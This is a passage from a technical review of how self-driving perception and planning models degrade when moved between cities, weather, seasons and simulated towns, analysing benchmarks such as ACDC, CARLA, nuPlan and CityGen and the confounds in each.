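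In these recordings, camera models lose a lot of accuracy when they are trained in Boston and tested in Singapore, or the reverse. The loss is larger than that from rain in nuScenes and often comparable to that from night. Darkness can't explain all of it. These conclusions apply to one pair of cities, and mostly to older camera-only networks.

The recordings can't show how much of the loss comes from tropical light or vegetation. If each difference between the cities adds a fixed amount to the loss, two cities give one equation with separate unknowns for light, plants, buildings, road layout, vehicle types and driving habits. Testing more networks on the same pair measures the total loss more precisely but doesn't separate its parts.

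Left-hand traffic is the clearest example of a difference that would cause errors even if Singapore had Boston's trees and sunlight. A left turn in Boston crosses the oncoming lane in a wide arc, while in Singapore it follows the nearer kerb. A planner trained in Boston and told to turn left in Singapore may aim for the wrong side of the next street. If the lanes are 3.5 metres wide, that mistake alone puts the end of its path at least 3.5 metres from the end of the human driver's.

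A team could estimate the harm from driving on the other side by training a second network on mirrored Boston data, with the images, map and paths flipped left to right and the left and right cameras swapped. This data would show left-hand traffic in Boston's light, although the writing on signs would be backwards. If the second network does better in Singapore than the one trained on the original data, the difference roughly measures that harm. Re-rendering Boston images in Singapore's style, as *CityGen* does with other cities, changes the appearance instead of the driving side.

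More cities would help only if they combine the differences in new ways. Sapporo is close to Boston's latitude but has left-hand traffic, while Panama City is in the tropics but has right-hand traffic. With recordings from all four cities, made with the same sensors, a team could compare northern and tropical cities separately for each side of the road. Buildings, plants and driving habits would still vary from city to city, so the design would need several cities of each type.

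## Tests that change one factor at a time

An experiment can test the same model on one street in different weather, or on different streets in the same weather, and measure each drop in performance, rather than compare two whole cities. In practice, something else nearly always changes too, and anyone applying the result to a new city needs to know what changed.

### The same Swiss streets in fog, rain, snow and darkness

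For *ACDC*, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) drove through Switzerland, mostly in towns, in fog, rain, snow and darkness, then drove the same routes on clear days. Software used the GPS tracks to pair each adverse image with a clear one from nearly the same spot. Each adverse recording has only one condition, so the foggy drives took place by day without rain or snow. The team kept the stretches where the condition was intense and labelled 4,006 adverse images, about 1,000 for each condition.

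Annotators first label whatever is certain in the adverse image, then use the clear image and the original video to label the rest, such as a road under snow. The scores therefore include some areas that annotators could not identify from the adverse image alone. Labelling took an average of 3.3 hours per image.

The pairs are not exact. Leta, Kyrkou and colleagues (2026), in *LiDSeg*, point out that nobody can record a busy street in two kinds of weather at the same moment, so the cars and pedestrians will have moved between recordings. The camera was also in front of the windscreen at night and on clear days, but behind it in fog, rain and snow.

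Sakaridis and colleagues scored networks only on the adverse images. The usual in-domain score therefore comes from Cityscapes, whose clear-weather images were taken on different streets with a different camera. After training on Cityscapes alone, HRNet, a strong network at the time, had an average IoU of 80.4 on Cityscapes and 35.3 on ACDC, a relative drop of 56%. Newer networks lose much less. The pretrained model in *FRIEREN* (2025) scored 81.86 on Cityscapes and 61.85 on ACDC, a relative drop of 24%.

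Bai, Zhuge and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Invariant Fusion and Refinement for Domain Generalized Semantic Segmentation*, list zero-shot scores by condition for four methods trained on Cityscapes, including their own, SIFR.

| Method | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBN, 2018 | 63.8 | 21.2 | 50.4 | 49.6 |
| HGFormer, 2023 | 69.9 | 52.7 | 72.0 | 68.6 |
| REIN, 2024 | 79.5 | 55.9 | 72.5 | 70.6 |
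| SIFR, 2026 | 83.7 | 57.9 | 74.2 | 75.3 |

REIN and SIFR use image features from a foundation model, a large network that was pretrained on general images and then kept fixed. Night is the hardest condition for every method, but the gap between it and the next hardest condition has shrunk. IBN scored 28 points lower at night than in snow, while SIFR scored 16 points lower at night than in rain. An engineer who used the 2018 scores to estimate a current network's loss at night would badly overestimate it.

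### How much of the ACDC drop is due to weather?

Sakaridis and colleagues also trained another network, DeepLabv3+, on each ACDC condition separately and tested each version on all four. Their results suggest that much of the drop from Cityscapes isn't specific to the condition.

| Training images | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, clear | 45.7 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 |
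| ACDC, fog | 68.7 | 40.7 | 63.5 | 59.1 |
| ACDC, night | 58.5 | 59.2 | 55.6 | 49.6 |
| ACDC, rain | 65.2 | 46.0 | 73.5 | 63.5 |
| ACDC, snow | 59.2 | 38.0 | 69.3 | 70.5 |

The results in this table can be compared by the share of the gap recovered, which is the improvement from a change in training divided by the difference between the target-trained and zero-shot scores. At night, the gap is 59.2 − 25.0, or 34.2 points. Training on rain images, all taken by day, raised the night score to 46.0, which recovers 21.0/34.2, or 61%, of the gap.

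The same calculation gives even higher shares for the other conditions. Training on rain images recovered 85% of the gap in fog and 75% in snow, and training on snow images recovered 82% of the gap in rain. Training on any ACDC condition teaches a network about Swiss streets and this camera, as well as about poor images in general. Testing the Cityscapes-trained network on the clear ACDC images would separate these explanations, because if it also did badly on those, weather would not be the main cause.

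Synthetic fog isolates the effect of fog because the foggy and clear images are otherwise identical. Leta and colleagues report that the score of DDRNet, a fast segmentation network, fell from 77.8 on clear Cityscapes images to 56.1 on the same images with dense fog added. The fog had an extinction coefficient of 0.02 per metre, or a visibility of about 150 metres.

Their own method adds a small second network that learns to reconstruct the clear image during training. At test time it no longer does this, but its internal features still help with the labelling. This reduced the loss in dense fog to between 2.5 and 2.8 points. Lidar detectors regained far less of their loss in real dense fog after training on simulated fog, because a network can learn to label a faint image but training can't restore missing echoes. The camera test is also easier, since the training and test fog come from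 the same simulation.

### New towns and new weather in a simulator

A simulator can change the town and the weather independently. Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017) introduced CARLA, an open-source driving simulator with two small towns. They trained driving systems in Town 1 under four kinds of weather. They then tested the systems in Town 2 under the same four kinds of weather, in Town 1 under two new kinds, and in Town 2 under the new kinds.

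One system was a modular pipeline with separate programs for perception, planning and control. Another used imitation learning, in which a network copies a human driver's steering, throttle and brake. A third learned by trial and error. It reached its destination on only 7% of routes with traffic even under the training conditions, so its results are of little use for judging transfer.

In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) repeated the comparison with a better imitation learner, CILRS, and a stricter test. A run failed if the car had any significant collision, whereas the 2017 test required only that the car reach its destination in time. The table gives success rates in percent.

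| System and traffic | Training town and weather | New weather | New town | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular pipeline, some traffic | 77 | 89 | 24 | 44 |
| Imitation learning, some traffic | 83 | 82 | 38 | 42 |
| CILRS, no traffic | 97 | 96 | 66 | 90 |
| CILRS, regular traffic | 83 | 77 | 49 | 56 |
| CILRS, dense traffic | 42 | 47 | 23 | 24 |

The new town reduced the systems' performance far more than the two new kinds of weather did. But Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out that the systems had trained in four kinds of weather and only one town. A fairer comparison would train the systems in four towns and test them in a fifth. None of the weather settings included night, so the results don't show how the systems would perform in the dark.

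The new town has different textures and building models as well as a different road layout, and *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning* (2017) points out its different visual style. Some of the loss in the "new town" column is therefore due to appearance.

In tests without traffic, CILRS scored 90% when both the town and the weather were new, but 66% when only the town was new. The training weather included heavy rain and clear sun, while the new weather was soft rain and wet roads at sunset. The new weather may have been easier, although the choice of weather hardly affected the score in the training town. The gap in the new town may be due to clear sun casting shadows from unfamiliar buildings across the road. Codevilla and colleagues list shadow patterns among the differences between the towns.

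More training data reversed this result. With 100 hours of demonstrations instead of 10, CILRS succeeded on 72% of routes without traffic in the new town, but on only 55% when the weather was new too. In 42% of those runs, the car ran out of time. Codevilla and colleagues found that networks trained on more data were more likely to stop and never restart, because a stationary car in the training data usually stays stationary.

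Chance also affects these scores. The researchers trained the same network twelve times, changing only the random seed, and its success rate in dense traffic varied by up to 42%. Starting from a pretrained image network reduced this variation only to 38%. A drop in performance measured on one trained network may therefore not apply to another with the same design and data.

### Paired routes with unfamiliar objects

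The Fail2Drive benchmark by Gerstenecker and colleagues controls the location more strictly. It consists of 100 pairs of CARLA routes, averaging 219 metres. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains a familiar situation and the other an unfamiliar one. Across seven driving models, the success rate fell by an average of 22.8% on the unfamiliar routes.

The next table covers the four models that drove well on familiar routes. It shows the average relative drop in the harmonic mean of success rate and driving score, which also counts traffic violations.

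| What changes | Example | Average drop |
|---|---|---|
| An object that needs no reaction | Roadworks beside the road | 4% |
| The look of something to brake for | An animal instead of a pedestrian | 7% |
| An obstacle to steer around | Roadworks without the warning sign | 34% |
| The behaviour required | A completely blocked road | 54% |

Appearance alone seems to matter little here. Three of the four models still stopped correctly when snow or stickers covered part of a stop sign. The fourth, SimLingo, recognised the signs but often stopped too far from the line, which raised its violation rate from 6% to 33%.

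Rearranging familiar objects did more harm. PlanT 2.0 scored 100 at some roadworks and zero after the researchers removed the traffic cones, although the main warning sign remained. This model gets the exact positions of objects from the simulator instead of using a camera, so its overall drop of 25.0%, the largest of the seven models, can't come from difficulty recognising unfamiliar images.

The 54% drop partly reflects harder tasks. In three of the four types of behavioural test, the familiar route has no obstacle, so the comparison is between an easy drive and a difficult one. A rule-based driver with access to the simulator's data lost only 1.7% overall, so the routes are solvable, but they may not be equally hard for a learned model.

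The benchmark also doesn't test light, weather or vegetation. Its behavioural tests require the car to do something new, such as wait behind a wall, whereas in a new city, other drivers may merge or give way differently. The ranking of the four categories therefore doesn't apply directly to cities.

### Five factors on replayed drives

Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, compared roads and appearance in a single study. They described each driving environment by five factors:

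- scene: rural or urban
- season: spring, summer, autumn or winter
- weather: dry, rain or snow
- time: day or night
- other road users: cars or animals

The tests ran in VISTA, a simulator that replays recordings of real drives and redraws the camera's view when the model steers away from the recorded path. Each environment had 100 episodes of 200 steps at 30 steps a second, which means each episode lasted less than seven seconds. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 93 metres in that time, so the test mostly measures whether a model can stay on the road over a short distance.

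The table shows the average drop in success when one factor changes, relative to each model's score in its training environment.

| Change | Average drop |
|---|---|
| Dry to rain | 7% |
| Summer to autumn | 10% |
| Cars to animals | 10% |
| Summer to spring | 15% |
| Day to night | 31% |
| Rural to urban | 31% |
| Night to day | 67% |
| Autumn to spring | 85% |

These averages come from different models, because a drop from autumn to spring can only be measured on a model trained in autumn. The one autumn-trained model that Mallak and Maalouf describe learned from a single recorded drive, while the main summer-trained models learned from 14. The 85% may therefore result more from the tiny training set than from spring leaves.

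The 7% figure for rain has a similar problem. All the rain results in the study are for urban roads, so only a model trained on urban roads can show the effect of rain alone. The study describes one such model, trained on three environments. It scored 93.1% in urban rain, and this one result, 6.9 points below a perfect score, appears to be the source of the 7% figure. Many of the other models had much weaker image features.

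Comparing one model across environments avoids this problem. The best model was trained only on dry rural roads on summer days and used features from BLIP-2, a foundation model pretrained on images and text. Its success rates, in percent, were as follows.

| Condition | Rural, cars | Rural, animals | Urban, cars | Urban, animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer day, dry | 100.0 | 97.3 | 60.6 | 63.6 |
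| Summer night, dry | 92.1 | 86.2 | 84.8 | 86.0 |
| Summer day, rain | – | – | 80.7 | 84.8 |
| Spring day, dry | 98.2 | 99.3 | – | – |
| Autumn day, dry | 96.6 | 99.2 | – | – |
| Winter day, snow | 99.1 | 98.7 | – | – |

On rural roads, this model lost about 8 points at night and less than 4 in any other season, including winter with snow. On urban roads by day, it lost 39 points. This is the clearest evidence so far that a change of road can matter more than a change of light or weather, at least for a model with strong pretrained features. But urban roads also have unfamiliar buildings, parked cars and clutter, so the 39-point loss is not due to road shape alone.

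### When night and rain seem to help

On dry urban roads, the model did 24 points better at night than by day. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that street lighting may make important edges easier to see. Street lighting may give an advantage over a dark rural road, but it is a less convincing explanation for better results than in daylight.

The urban daytime score was also higher in rain (80.7) than in dry weather (60.6), although rain makes roads harder to see. A better explanation for both results is that the dry daytime recordings show streets that are harder to drive. VISTA replays real drives, so changing the label from day to night means switching to another recording, which may have wider lanes, gentler bends or fewer parked cars.

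If so, the 39-point loss on urban roads is partly due to a difficult set of recordings. The urban night score is only 7 points below the rural night score, and with animals instead of cars the two are nearly equal. Neither 39 nor 7 points is a reliable estimate of the drop in score when moving from rural to urban roads.

The season comparisons have the same weakness. The study matches environments on its five labels, but it does not describe driving the same road in each season, so a spring recording could differ from an autumn one in its bends and lane widths as well as its leaves. This matters a great deal for the 85% drop, because a model that has learned from one drive may fail on any unfamiliar bend. It matters less for the BLIP-2 model, whose losses in spring and autumn were very small.

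If the 100 episodes were independent, a success rate near 61% would have a margin of error of roughly 10 points either way. But episodes from the same recorded drive share the same road and light, so the true margin is probably wider.

### Combinations of changes

Moving from rural to urban roads and from day to night together lowered success by a measured average of 29%, less than the 31% drop from either change alone. Adding the two separate drops would give 62%. If each change removed 31% of whatever success remained, the combined drop would be 1 − 0.69², or 52%.

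Other combinations did far more harm. Moving from spring to summer and from day to night caused an 81% drop, and adding animals raised this to 83%. Mallak and Maalouf conclude that changes of season and time of day make each other worse. But a drop from spring to summer can be measured only in models trained in spring. The one the study describes had five training drives and no foundation-model features, while the average for urban roads at night includes the strongest models.

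To test whether two changes interact, an engineer needs four scores from the same model: with neither change, with each change alone, and with both. BLIP-2 has all four for urban roads and night. Multiplying its scores for each change alone predicts 56% (0.606 × 0.921) for urban roads at night, but it scored 84.8%. The two changes interact in these data, though the difficult urban daytime recordings could explain the interaction.

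The BLIP-2 model averaged 89.0% with one change, 87.6% with two and 89.8% with three, but the last figure is weak evidence that a third change does no harm. It covers only three environments. One is a snowy rural road, where the model scored 98.7%, and none is a dry urban road by day, where it scored worst.

### What the extra data and pretrained features changed

Foundation-model features helped more than any change in the training data. Mallak and Maalouf averaged each model's success over all the unfamiliar environments.

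| Model trained on rural summer days | Average success |
|---|---|
| Simple fully connected network | 36.9% |
| Convolutional network | 40.4% |
| Vision transformer | 57.2% |
| Vision transformer, 16 frames at a time | 49.2% |
| Vision transformer with DINO features | 84.0% |
| Vision transformer with CLIP features | 86.4% |
| Vision transformer with BLIP-2 features | 88.5% |

The BLIP-2 model's features scored best but were by far the slowest to compute, at about 2.4 seconds per image. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 33 metres in that time. The DINO model scored only 4.5 points lower and took about 40 milliseconds, so it is the more realistic choice for a car.

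The study reports a gain of 11.8 points from increasing the training set from 5 drives to 14, but the smaller set was from spring and the larger one from summer, so the gain can't be attributed to size alone. With summer drives in both sets, the gain was only 4.8 points, from 52.4% to 57.2%. Training on one autumn drive gave 51.5%, so the choice of drives can matter as much as their number.

Mallak and Maalouf also recommend training in winter and snow if only one factor is likely to change, because the winter-trained model scored 98% in such tests. But only one of the 16 environments in the BLIP-2 results, a snowy rural road with animals instead of cars, differs from that model's training environment in a single factor. Replacing cars with animals is a much easier change than moving to a city or driving at night. Across all unfamiliar environments, the winter-trained model scored 50.9%,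 slightly below the summer-trained model's 52.4%.

Adding rural night drives to the BLIP-2 model's training data raised its score on dry urban roads by day from 60.6% to 70.1%, although the added drives contained no urban roads. Varied light seems to have helped the model with unfamiliar streets.

Adding urban daytime drives as well helped even more. The score on dry urban roads with animals reached 87.5%, compared with 63.6% for the original model. The score in urban rain rose from 78.7% to 93.1%, although none of the added drives was in rain. The score on winter roads fell from 99.4% to 94.1%, which matters little to a team moving to a city without snow.

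### Repainting Singapore as Boston

*CityGen* changes a city's appearance while keeping its roads. It projects the outlines of lanes and labelled objects in a Singapore scene into each camera's view. An image generator then paints a new street over these outlines, taking its style from another model's captions of unlabelled Boston images, which describe features such as buildings, plants and light. The lanes and objects stay where they were, so the original labels still apply.

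Three networks were trained first on the repainted images and then on real Singapore images, and were then tested in Boston. A control used captions of Singapore instead, which produced the same number of synthetic images without Boston's style.

| Score in Boston | Singapore images only | Repainted, Singapore captions | Repainted, Boston captions | Real images from both cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
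| Detection, mAP | 10.18 | 11.24 | 13.06 | 16.45 |
| Detection, NDS | 28.05 | 32.01 | 33.95 | 34.82 |
| Map, IoU | 43.47 | 46.12 | 50.84 | 76.01 |
| Planning, L2 error (m) | 1.045 | 1.169 | 0.984 | 0.871 |
| Planning, collision rate | 0.442% | 0.436% | 0.350% | 0.373% |

For detection, the share of the gap recovered is

(13.06 − 10.18) / (16.45 − 10.18) = 46%

For the map it is (50.84 − 43.47) / (76.01 − 43.47), or 23%. Some of this gain comes from having more varied images, which the control also provides. Subtracting the control's score instead of the zero-shot score leaves (13.06 − 11.24) / 6.27, or 29%, for detection and (50.84 − 46.12) / 32.54, or 15%, for the map. These are the best available estimates of how much Boston's style contributes, but they include the effect of daylight because all the Boston recordings in nuScenes are from daytime.

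The NDS results support the detection estimate. Repainting recovered 87% of the NDS gap, but the control accounts for most of that recovery, and Boston's style again contributes 29%.

The planning results are too unstable for the same calculation. Repainting with Boston captions recovered 35% of the gap in L2 error, but the error with the control was higher than with no synthetic images. Subtracting the control would therefore attribute 106% of the gap to style. The collision rate after repainting was even lower than that of the planner trained on both cities.

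The shares also depend on the score in the last column, which is meant to be the best a network could achieve. The networks that produced this score trained on the full nuScenes dataset. *CityGen* describes the test in one place as all Boston scenes and in another as Boston's Seaport district, and it does not state that the test scenes were excluded from training. If training included those scenes, the networks' scores would be too high and the shares too low.

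The map score of 76.01 looks suspiciously high beside the zero-shot 43.47, but 16.45 mAP is very low for a detector tested on scenes it had already seen, so the evidence is mixed. If the true upper score for the map were, say, 60, repainting would have recovered 45% of the gap and style alone 29%, almost the same as for detection.

The last column also reflects more data, because Singapore supplies less than half of the nuScenes training set. More Singapore recordings would probably close some of the remaining gap, so Boston's roads and traffic don't account for all of it.

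Imperfect repainting could make appearance seem less important than it is. A caption can mention brick houses and bare trees, but it can't specify the exact texture of the asphalt or how a particular camera handles glare. The generator may also blur small objects or add details that no real street has. If it fails to reproduce part of Boston's look, the effect of that part stays in the unrecovered gap and is easy to mistake for an effect of road layout.

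Repainting Boston's own scenes in Boston's style would measure this error. The repainted images would have the same roads, traffic and captions as the real ones, so comparing networks trained on each set would show how much the repainting itself lowers performance in Boston.

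## Drops that remain when appearance is taken away

*CityGen* changed a city's appearance and kept its roads. Researchers can remove appearance altogether by giving a planner only a map and the positions of nearby road users. Light, rain and leaves can't alter those inputs directly. If the planner does much worse in a new city, the likely causes are the roads and how people use them.

Appearance could still have an indirect effect, because people drive differently in bad weather and because the recorded positions came from sensors. Most of the evidence comes from nuPlan, a dataset that largely avoids both problems. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), in *Towards learning-based planning*, describe its 1,282 hours of human driving in Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore, none of it at night or in heavy rain. Their software located road users in lidar scans, using the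 frames before and after each moment. When they added typical detection errors to these positions, a learned planner's score fell only from 0.67 to 0.64.

### A planner that receives no images

In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) used nuPlan to train a policy, a network that chooses a car's next movement. At each step, the policy receives 2,984 numbers, none of which come from a camera image. Six describe the car and its goal, 378 describe up to 63 other vehicles, and 2,600 describe up to 200 pieces of road.

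The policy learned by copying human drivers in 3,200 Boston scenes. It then drove through 800 nine-second Singapore scenes in a simulator, and failed if it didn't come within 2 metres of its goal in that time. It failed in 57.7% of episodes. The car left the road and failed in 36.0% of all episodes, and collided and failed in 3.9%, with some episodes counted in both groups. In another 20.5%, it ran out of time without leaving the road or colliding.

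| Trained in | Tested in | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | Boston | 44.2% |
| Boston | Singapore | 57.7% |
| Singapore | Singapore | 44.5% |
| Singapore | Boston | 63.3% |

The Boston policy also failed often in Boston, so moving it to Singapore raised its failure rate by only about 13.5 points. Moving the Singapore policy to Boston raised its rate by about 19. The two policies failed about equally often in the cities where they were trained, so Singapore isn't harder in itself.

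The high failure rates at home come partly from the small training set and partly from the policy having to choose from a fixed list of movements. Even the recorded human paths missed the goal in 11.7% of Singapore episodes when rounded to those movements.

The 36.0% for leaving the road has no such baseline, because Wang and colleagues don't break down the failures of a policy in its own city. The figure also depends on the direction of the move. When the Singapore policy drove in Boston, failures that involved leaving the road were less common, at 26.9% of episodes, while those with a collision were more common, at 11.2%. Narrow lanes may explain part of the difference. In one Singapore example, two cars under the Boston policy drifted off a narrow road within 2.4 seconds.

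### How much is due to driving on the left?

Wang and colleagues mirrored the Singapore scenes so that traffic kept right, then retested the Boston policy. This is similar to the mirroring test suggested earlier for camera models. The policy's success rate rose from 42.3% to 44.0%, which recovers 13% of the gap to the Singapore-trained policy. Mirroring the Boston scenes for the Singapore policy recovered 8%. Gains of under two points on 800 scenes could be due to chance.

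Driving side causes some failures. In one Boston episode, a car driven by the Singapore policy drifted into the oncoming lane and hit another car head-on after 3.6 seconds. But driving side matters most in turns, and only about 16% of moving vehicles in the Singapore test scenes had a goal more than 30° from their initial heading. The mirroring test therefore probably understates the harm over a whole journey.

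Karnchanachari and colleagues tested UrbanDriver, another planner that doesn't use images, after training it only in Las Vegas. The closed-loop nuPlan score runs from 0 to 1 and combines progress, safety, comfort and traffic rules. It drops to zero if the car leaves the drivable area. The open-loop score measures only how closely the planned path matches the human one.

| Tested in | Open loop | Closed loop, recorded traffic | Closed loop, reacting traffic |
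|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Boston | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Pittsburgh | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| Singapore | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.18 |

Karnchanachari and colleagues suggest that left-hand traffic explains Singapore's low score. With reacting traffic, the planner's score fell by 0.39 there, but it also fell by 0.25 in Pittsburgh, where traffic keeps right as it does in Las Vegas. A large drop therefore doesn't require a switch to the other side of the road. *NuPlan* (2021), which introduced the dataset, lists other differences, including Las Vegas junctions with up to eight parallel lanes in each direction, double parking in Boston and Pittsburgh's custom for who goes first in a left turn.

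There are no scores for UrbanDriver trained in each of the other cities, so some of these losses could reflect harder streets. Results for PDM-C, a rule-based planner that finds its path on the map and has no training city, suggest that harder streets explain only a small part. *Planning with Adaptive World Models for Autonomous Driving* (Vasudevan, Peri and colleagues, 2024) reports that PDM-C scored 95.2 out of 100 in Las Vegas, 94.5 in Boston, 94.2 in Singapore and 90.6 in Pittsburgh. Pittsburgh is slightly harder, but a planner that follows the map does almost as well in Singapore as in Las Vegas. UrbanDriver's low score in Singapore must therefore come mostly from what it did or didn't learn in Las Vegas.

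### Practice on the Singapore map

Wang and colleagues then trained the Boston policy further on Singapore's map, without recordings of local drivers. Their method, NOMAD, places cars at random on the map's lanes and gives each one a goal. Copies of the same policy drive all the moving cars (self-play). A car gains 1 point for reaching its goal and loses 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road. A further penalty keeps the policy close to the original Boston one, to preserve its human-like driving.

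After a billion simulated steps, the failure rate in Singapore was 7.7%. Failures involving leaving the road fell from 36.0% to 0.9%, and failures involving a collision fell from 3.9% to 0.7%. In the reverse direction, practice on Boston's map reduced the failure rate from 63.3% to 13.6%.

The researchers used Singapore's recordings to estimate the city's traffic density and to set a rough speed limit from the fastest vehicle at the start of each scene, but neither gives the policy a path to copy.

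The improvement of 50 points is nearly four times the 13.5 points lost in the move, so practice must have corrected many weaknesses that the policy also had in Boston. To separate this general improvement from adaptation to Singapore, Wang and colleagues gave a copy of the policy the same kind of practice entirely in Boston, then tested it in Singapore. It did better than the original policy but had much lower success rates than the one that practised on Singapore's map. This control is the strongest evidence in the study that road layout matters. However, the paper plots the result without giving figures, so it doesn't provide a percentage for layout. The Boston practice also started from recorded traffic scenes, while the Singapore practice used random ones.

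### Layout against local habits

Self-play can't teach local habits, because every driver the policy meets is a copy of itself. The study's realism score measures how closely the policy's driving resembles that of recorded Singapore drivers, on a scale from 0 to 1. During practice, the part of the score for staying on the road rose from about 0.55 to 0.87 as the policy learned Singapore's roads, but the part for speed, acceleration and turning fell from 0.51 to 0.42.

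A policy can achieve a high success rate in this test without human driving habits. One trained only through self-play, with no human examples, reached about 99%, although its realism score was lower than NOMAD's. The 7.7% failure rate therefore doesn't show that the adapted policy would fit into real Singapore traffic.

Wang and colleagues also tested NOMAD among vehicles that followed their recorded paths. It succeeded less often than among copies of itself, but far more often than the original policy. The recorded vehicles reflect local driving habits but can't react, so a driver who would have braked for NOMAD's car may hit it instead. The lower success rate reflects both the unfamiliar habits and these artificial collisions.

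Vasudevan and colleagues measured driving habits more directly by fitting a simple car-following model to each city's recordings. The best-fitting minimum gap to the vehicle ahead was 1 metre in Boston and Las Vegas, 2 metres in Pittsburgh and 2.5 metres in Singapore. Their planner, AdaptiveDriver, takes its possible paths from the map and uses a trained network only to predict how other drivers will respond. The team trained that network on three of the cities and tested the planner in the fourth.

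In the test by Vasudevan and colleagues, leaving a city out lowered the score by at most 0.40 points out of 100 with reacting traffic and 0.79 with recorded traffic. These small losses are weak evidence that local habits hardly matter, because nuPlan's reacting vehicles follow the same fixed rule in every city, which removes most of the habits the test would need to include. AdaptiveDriver also gains little from its predictions, since PDM-C, which assumes that other vehicles keep a constant speed, scored only about a point lower in Singapore. The losses are stronger evidence that taking the path from a correct map avoids much of the loss between cities.

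### Leaving one city out

In *To Route or to Adapt?*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) ran a leave-one-city-out test with a diffusion planner, which refines random noise into a path. Its inputs are lanes, the route, neighbouring vehicles and the car's own state, so appearance again plays no direct part. They added an adapter, a small set of trainable weights, to an existing planner and trained the adapter on three nuPlan cities at a time.

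The score is the greatest sideways distance, within eight seconds, between the planned path and the line of the car's starting lane. The table gives the average score in metres over 50 scenes per city, and each adapter result is the mean of three training runs.

| Adapter training | Boston | Pittsburgh | Las Vegas | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 2.17 | 4.51 | 1.86 | 8.64 |
| Without Boston | 1.63 | 3.15 | 1.25 | 5.10 |
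| Without Pittsburgh | 1.71 | 3.40 | 1.37 | 5.61 |
| Without Las Vegas | 1.71 | 3.27 | 1.34 | 5.44 |
| Without Singapore | 1.71 | 3.49 | 1.42 | 5.60 |

Singapore has the largest offset in every row, including the three in which the adapter trained on Singapore. Its offset averaged 5.38 metres with Singapore in the training data and 5.60 metres without it. This 4% difference is well within the variation between training runs. Leaving out any other city made a smaller difference in metres.

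These small differences don't show that left-hand traffic is harmless or that planners transfer well. Each city was held out only from the training of the adapter, which has about 89,000 weights. The existing planner had already been trained on nuPlan, probably including the held-out city.

The score is also a poor measure of driving, because a correct turn at a junction produces a large sideways offset and driving straight on produces almost none. In closed-loop tests, the adapted planners scored lower than the original in all four cities. The adapter trained without data from Singapore reduced the offset there by 35%, but the closed-loop score fell from 0.858 to 0.598, and the planner stayed within the drivable area less often.

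A separate test in the same paper isolates layout better, because neither appearance nor other people's behaviour could affect the result. Li and colleagues took a planner trained at four other sites and tested it on three maps in Aichi Prefecture, Japan, in scenes with no other road users. The average offset was 4.5 metres on a research campus, 4.8 metres in a suburb and 31.9 metres in an open park. The park's layout differed from that of the training sites, which all had paired lanes in opposite directions.

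Changing only the road shapes in the training data reduced the offset in the park from 46.3 to 21.4 metres for a version of the planner without site-specific weights. The researchers rotated lanes by up to 45°, bent them by up to 3 metres and removed some lane boundaries. The test covers very few roads, and some of the reduction could come from the planner going straighter.

### German cars and American cars

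Car size is an older example of a geometric shift, from lidar detection. In *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained the PointRCNN detector on KITTI, recorded around Karlsruhe, and tested it on Waymo data from Phoenix, Mountain View and San Francisco. As in the Kirkland test, a detection needed an IoU of at least 0.7 to count.

| Detector tested on Waymo | Average precision for cars |
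|---|---|
| Trained on KITTI | 12.3 |
| Trained on KITTI with resized cars | 49.4 |
| Trained on KITTI, boxes corrected to their true size | 63.0 |
| Trained on Waymo | 67.9 |

The detector found many cars but drew boxes of the wrong size around them. Under the scoring rule, a box that is 10% too small in each dimension but otherwise perfect has an IoU of 0.9³, or 0.73, and counts as correct, while one that is 12% too small has an IoU of 0.68 and counts as a miss. When the researchers ignored height and compared only the outlines on the ground, the KITTI-trained detector scored 43.9 instead of 12.3, compared with 85.9 for the Waymo-trained one.

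To correct the sizes, they calculated the difference between the average German and American car. They stretched the labelled boxes in the KITTI data by that amount, along with the lidar points inside them, and trained the detector further. This closed 67% of the gap without any labelled American scenes. Adding the same difference directly to the detector's output barely helped. The detector had already enlarged some boxes in response to the larger cars, so the correction often made them too large.

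Giving detected cars their true sizes recovered 91% of the gap, but that figure overstates the effect of regional car size, because true sizes would help a locally trained detector too. On Argoverse, recorded in Miami and Pittsburgh, the KITTI-trained detector scored 50.9 with true sizes, higher than the 44.2 that a detector trained on Argoverse scored without them.

Later work points to causes other than region. *MDT3D* (2023) found that box sizes also depend on labelling rules: one dataset's cyclist boxes cover only the bicycle, while KITTI's include the rider. *Domain Adaptation for Different Sensor Configurations in 3D Object Detection* (2025) notes that changing the sensor layout can severely reduce a detector's accuracy. KITTI and Waymo use different lidars. In *Robust LIDAR Sensor-to-Sensor Domain Generalization via Accumulated-Point Scene Completion* (2026), a method for labelling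 lidar points improved transfer between nuScenes and Waymo but slightly worsened transfer to or from KITTI. A result from one pair of datasets may therefore not apply to another.

*Winning Solution to UrbanTwin Sim2Real LiDAR Challenge 2026 (V2X-Real Track)* (2026) cites the size finding as a reason for treating the sizes of trucks and pedestrians separately in detector design. But car size didn't explain the loss in Kirkland, so the finding doesn't apply to every move between regions.

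### Why these losses can't be subtracted from a camera model's

Layout and behaviour can cause a large drop even without changes in light, weather or plants, but they may not cause the same share of a camera model's drop. The Boston policy's success rate fell by 24% in relative terms when it moved to Singapore, while the camera-based SparseDrive had a 66% higher L2 error there than after local training. The 42-point difference between these figures doesn't measure the effect of appearance, because the percentages come from different scores and the two planners differ in design and training.

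Even with the same score, the causes of failure can overlap. Suppose unfamiliar roads alone would make a planner fail in 14 of 100 episodes, and low sun alone in 10. Together they would cause 14 failures if all the low-sun failures fall in episodes the planner would fail anyway because of the roads, and 24 if none do. The total could be higher still if glare hides the kerb and the planner needs to see the kerb clearly to handle an unfamiliar bend.

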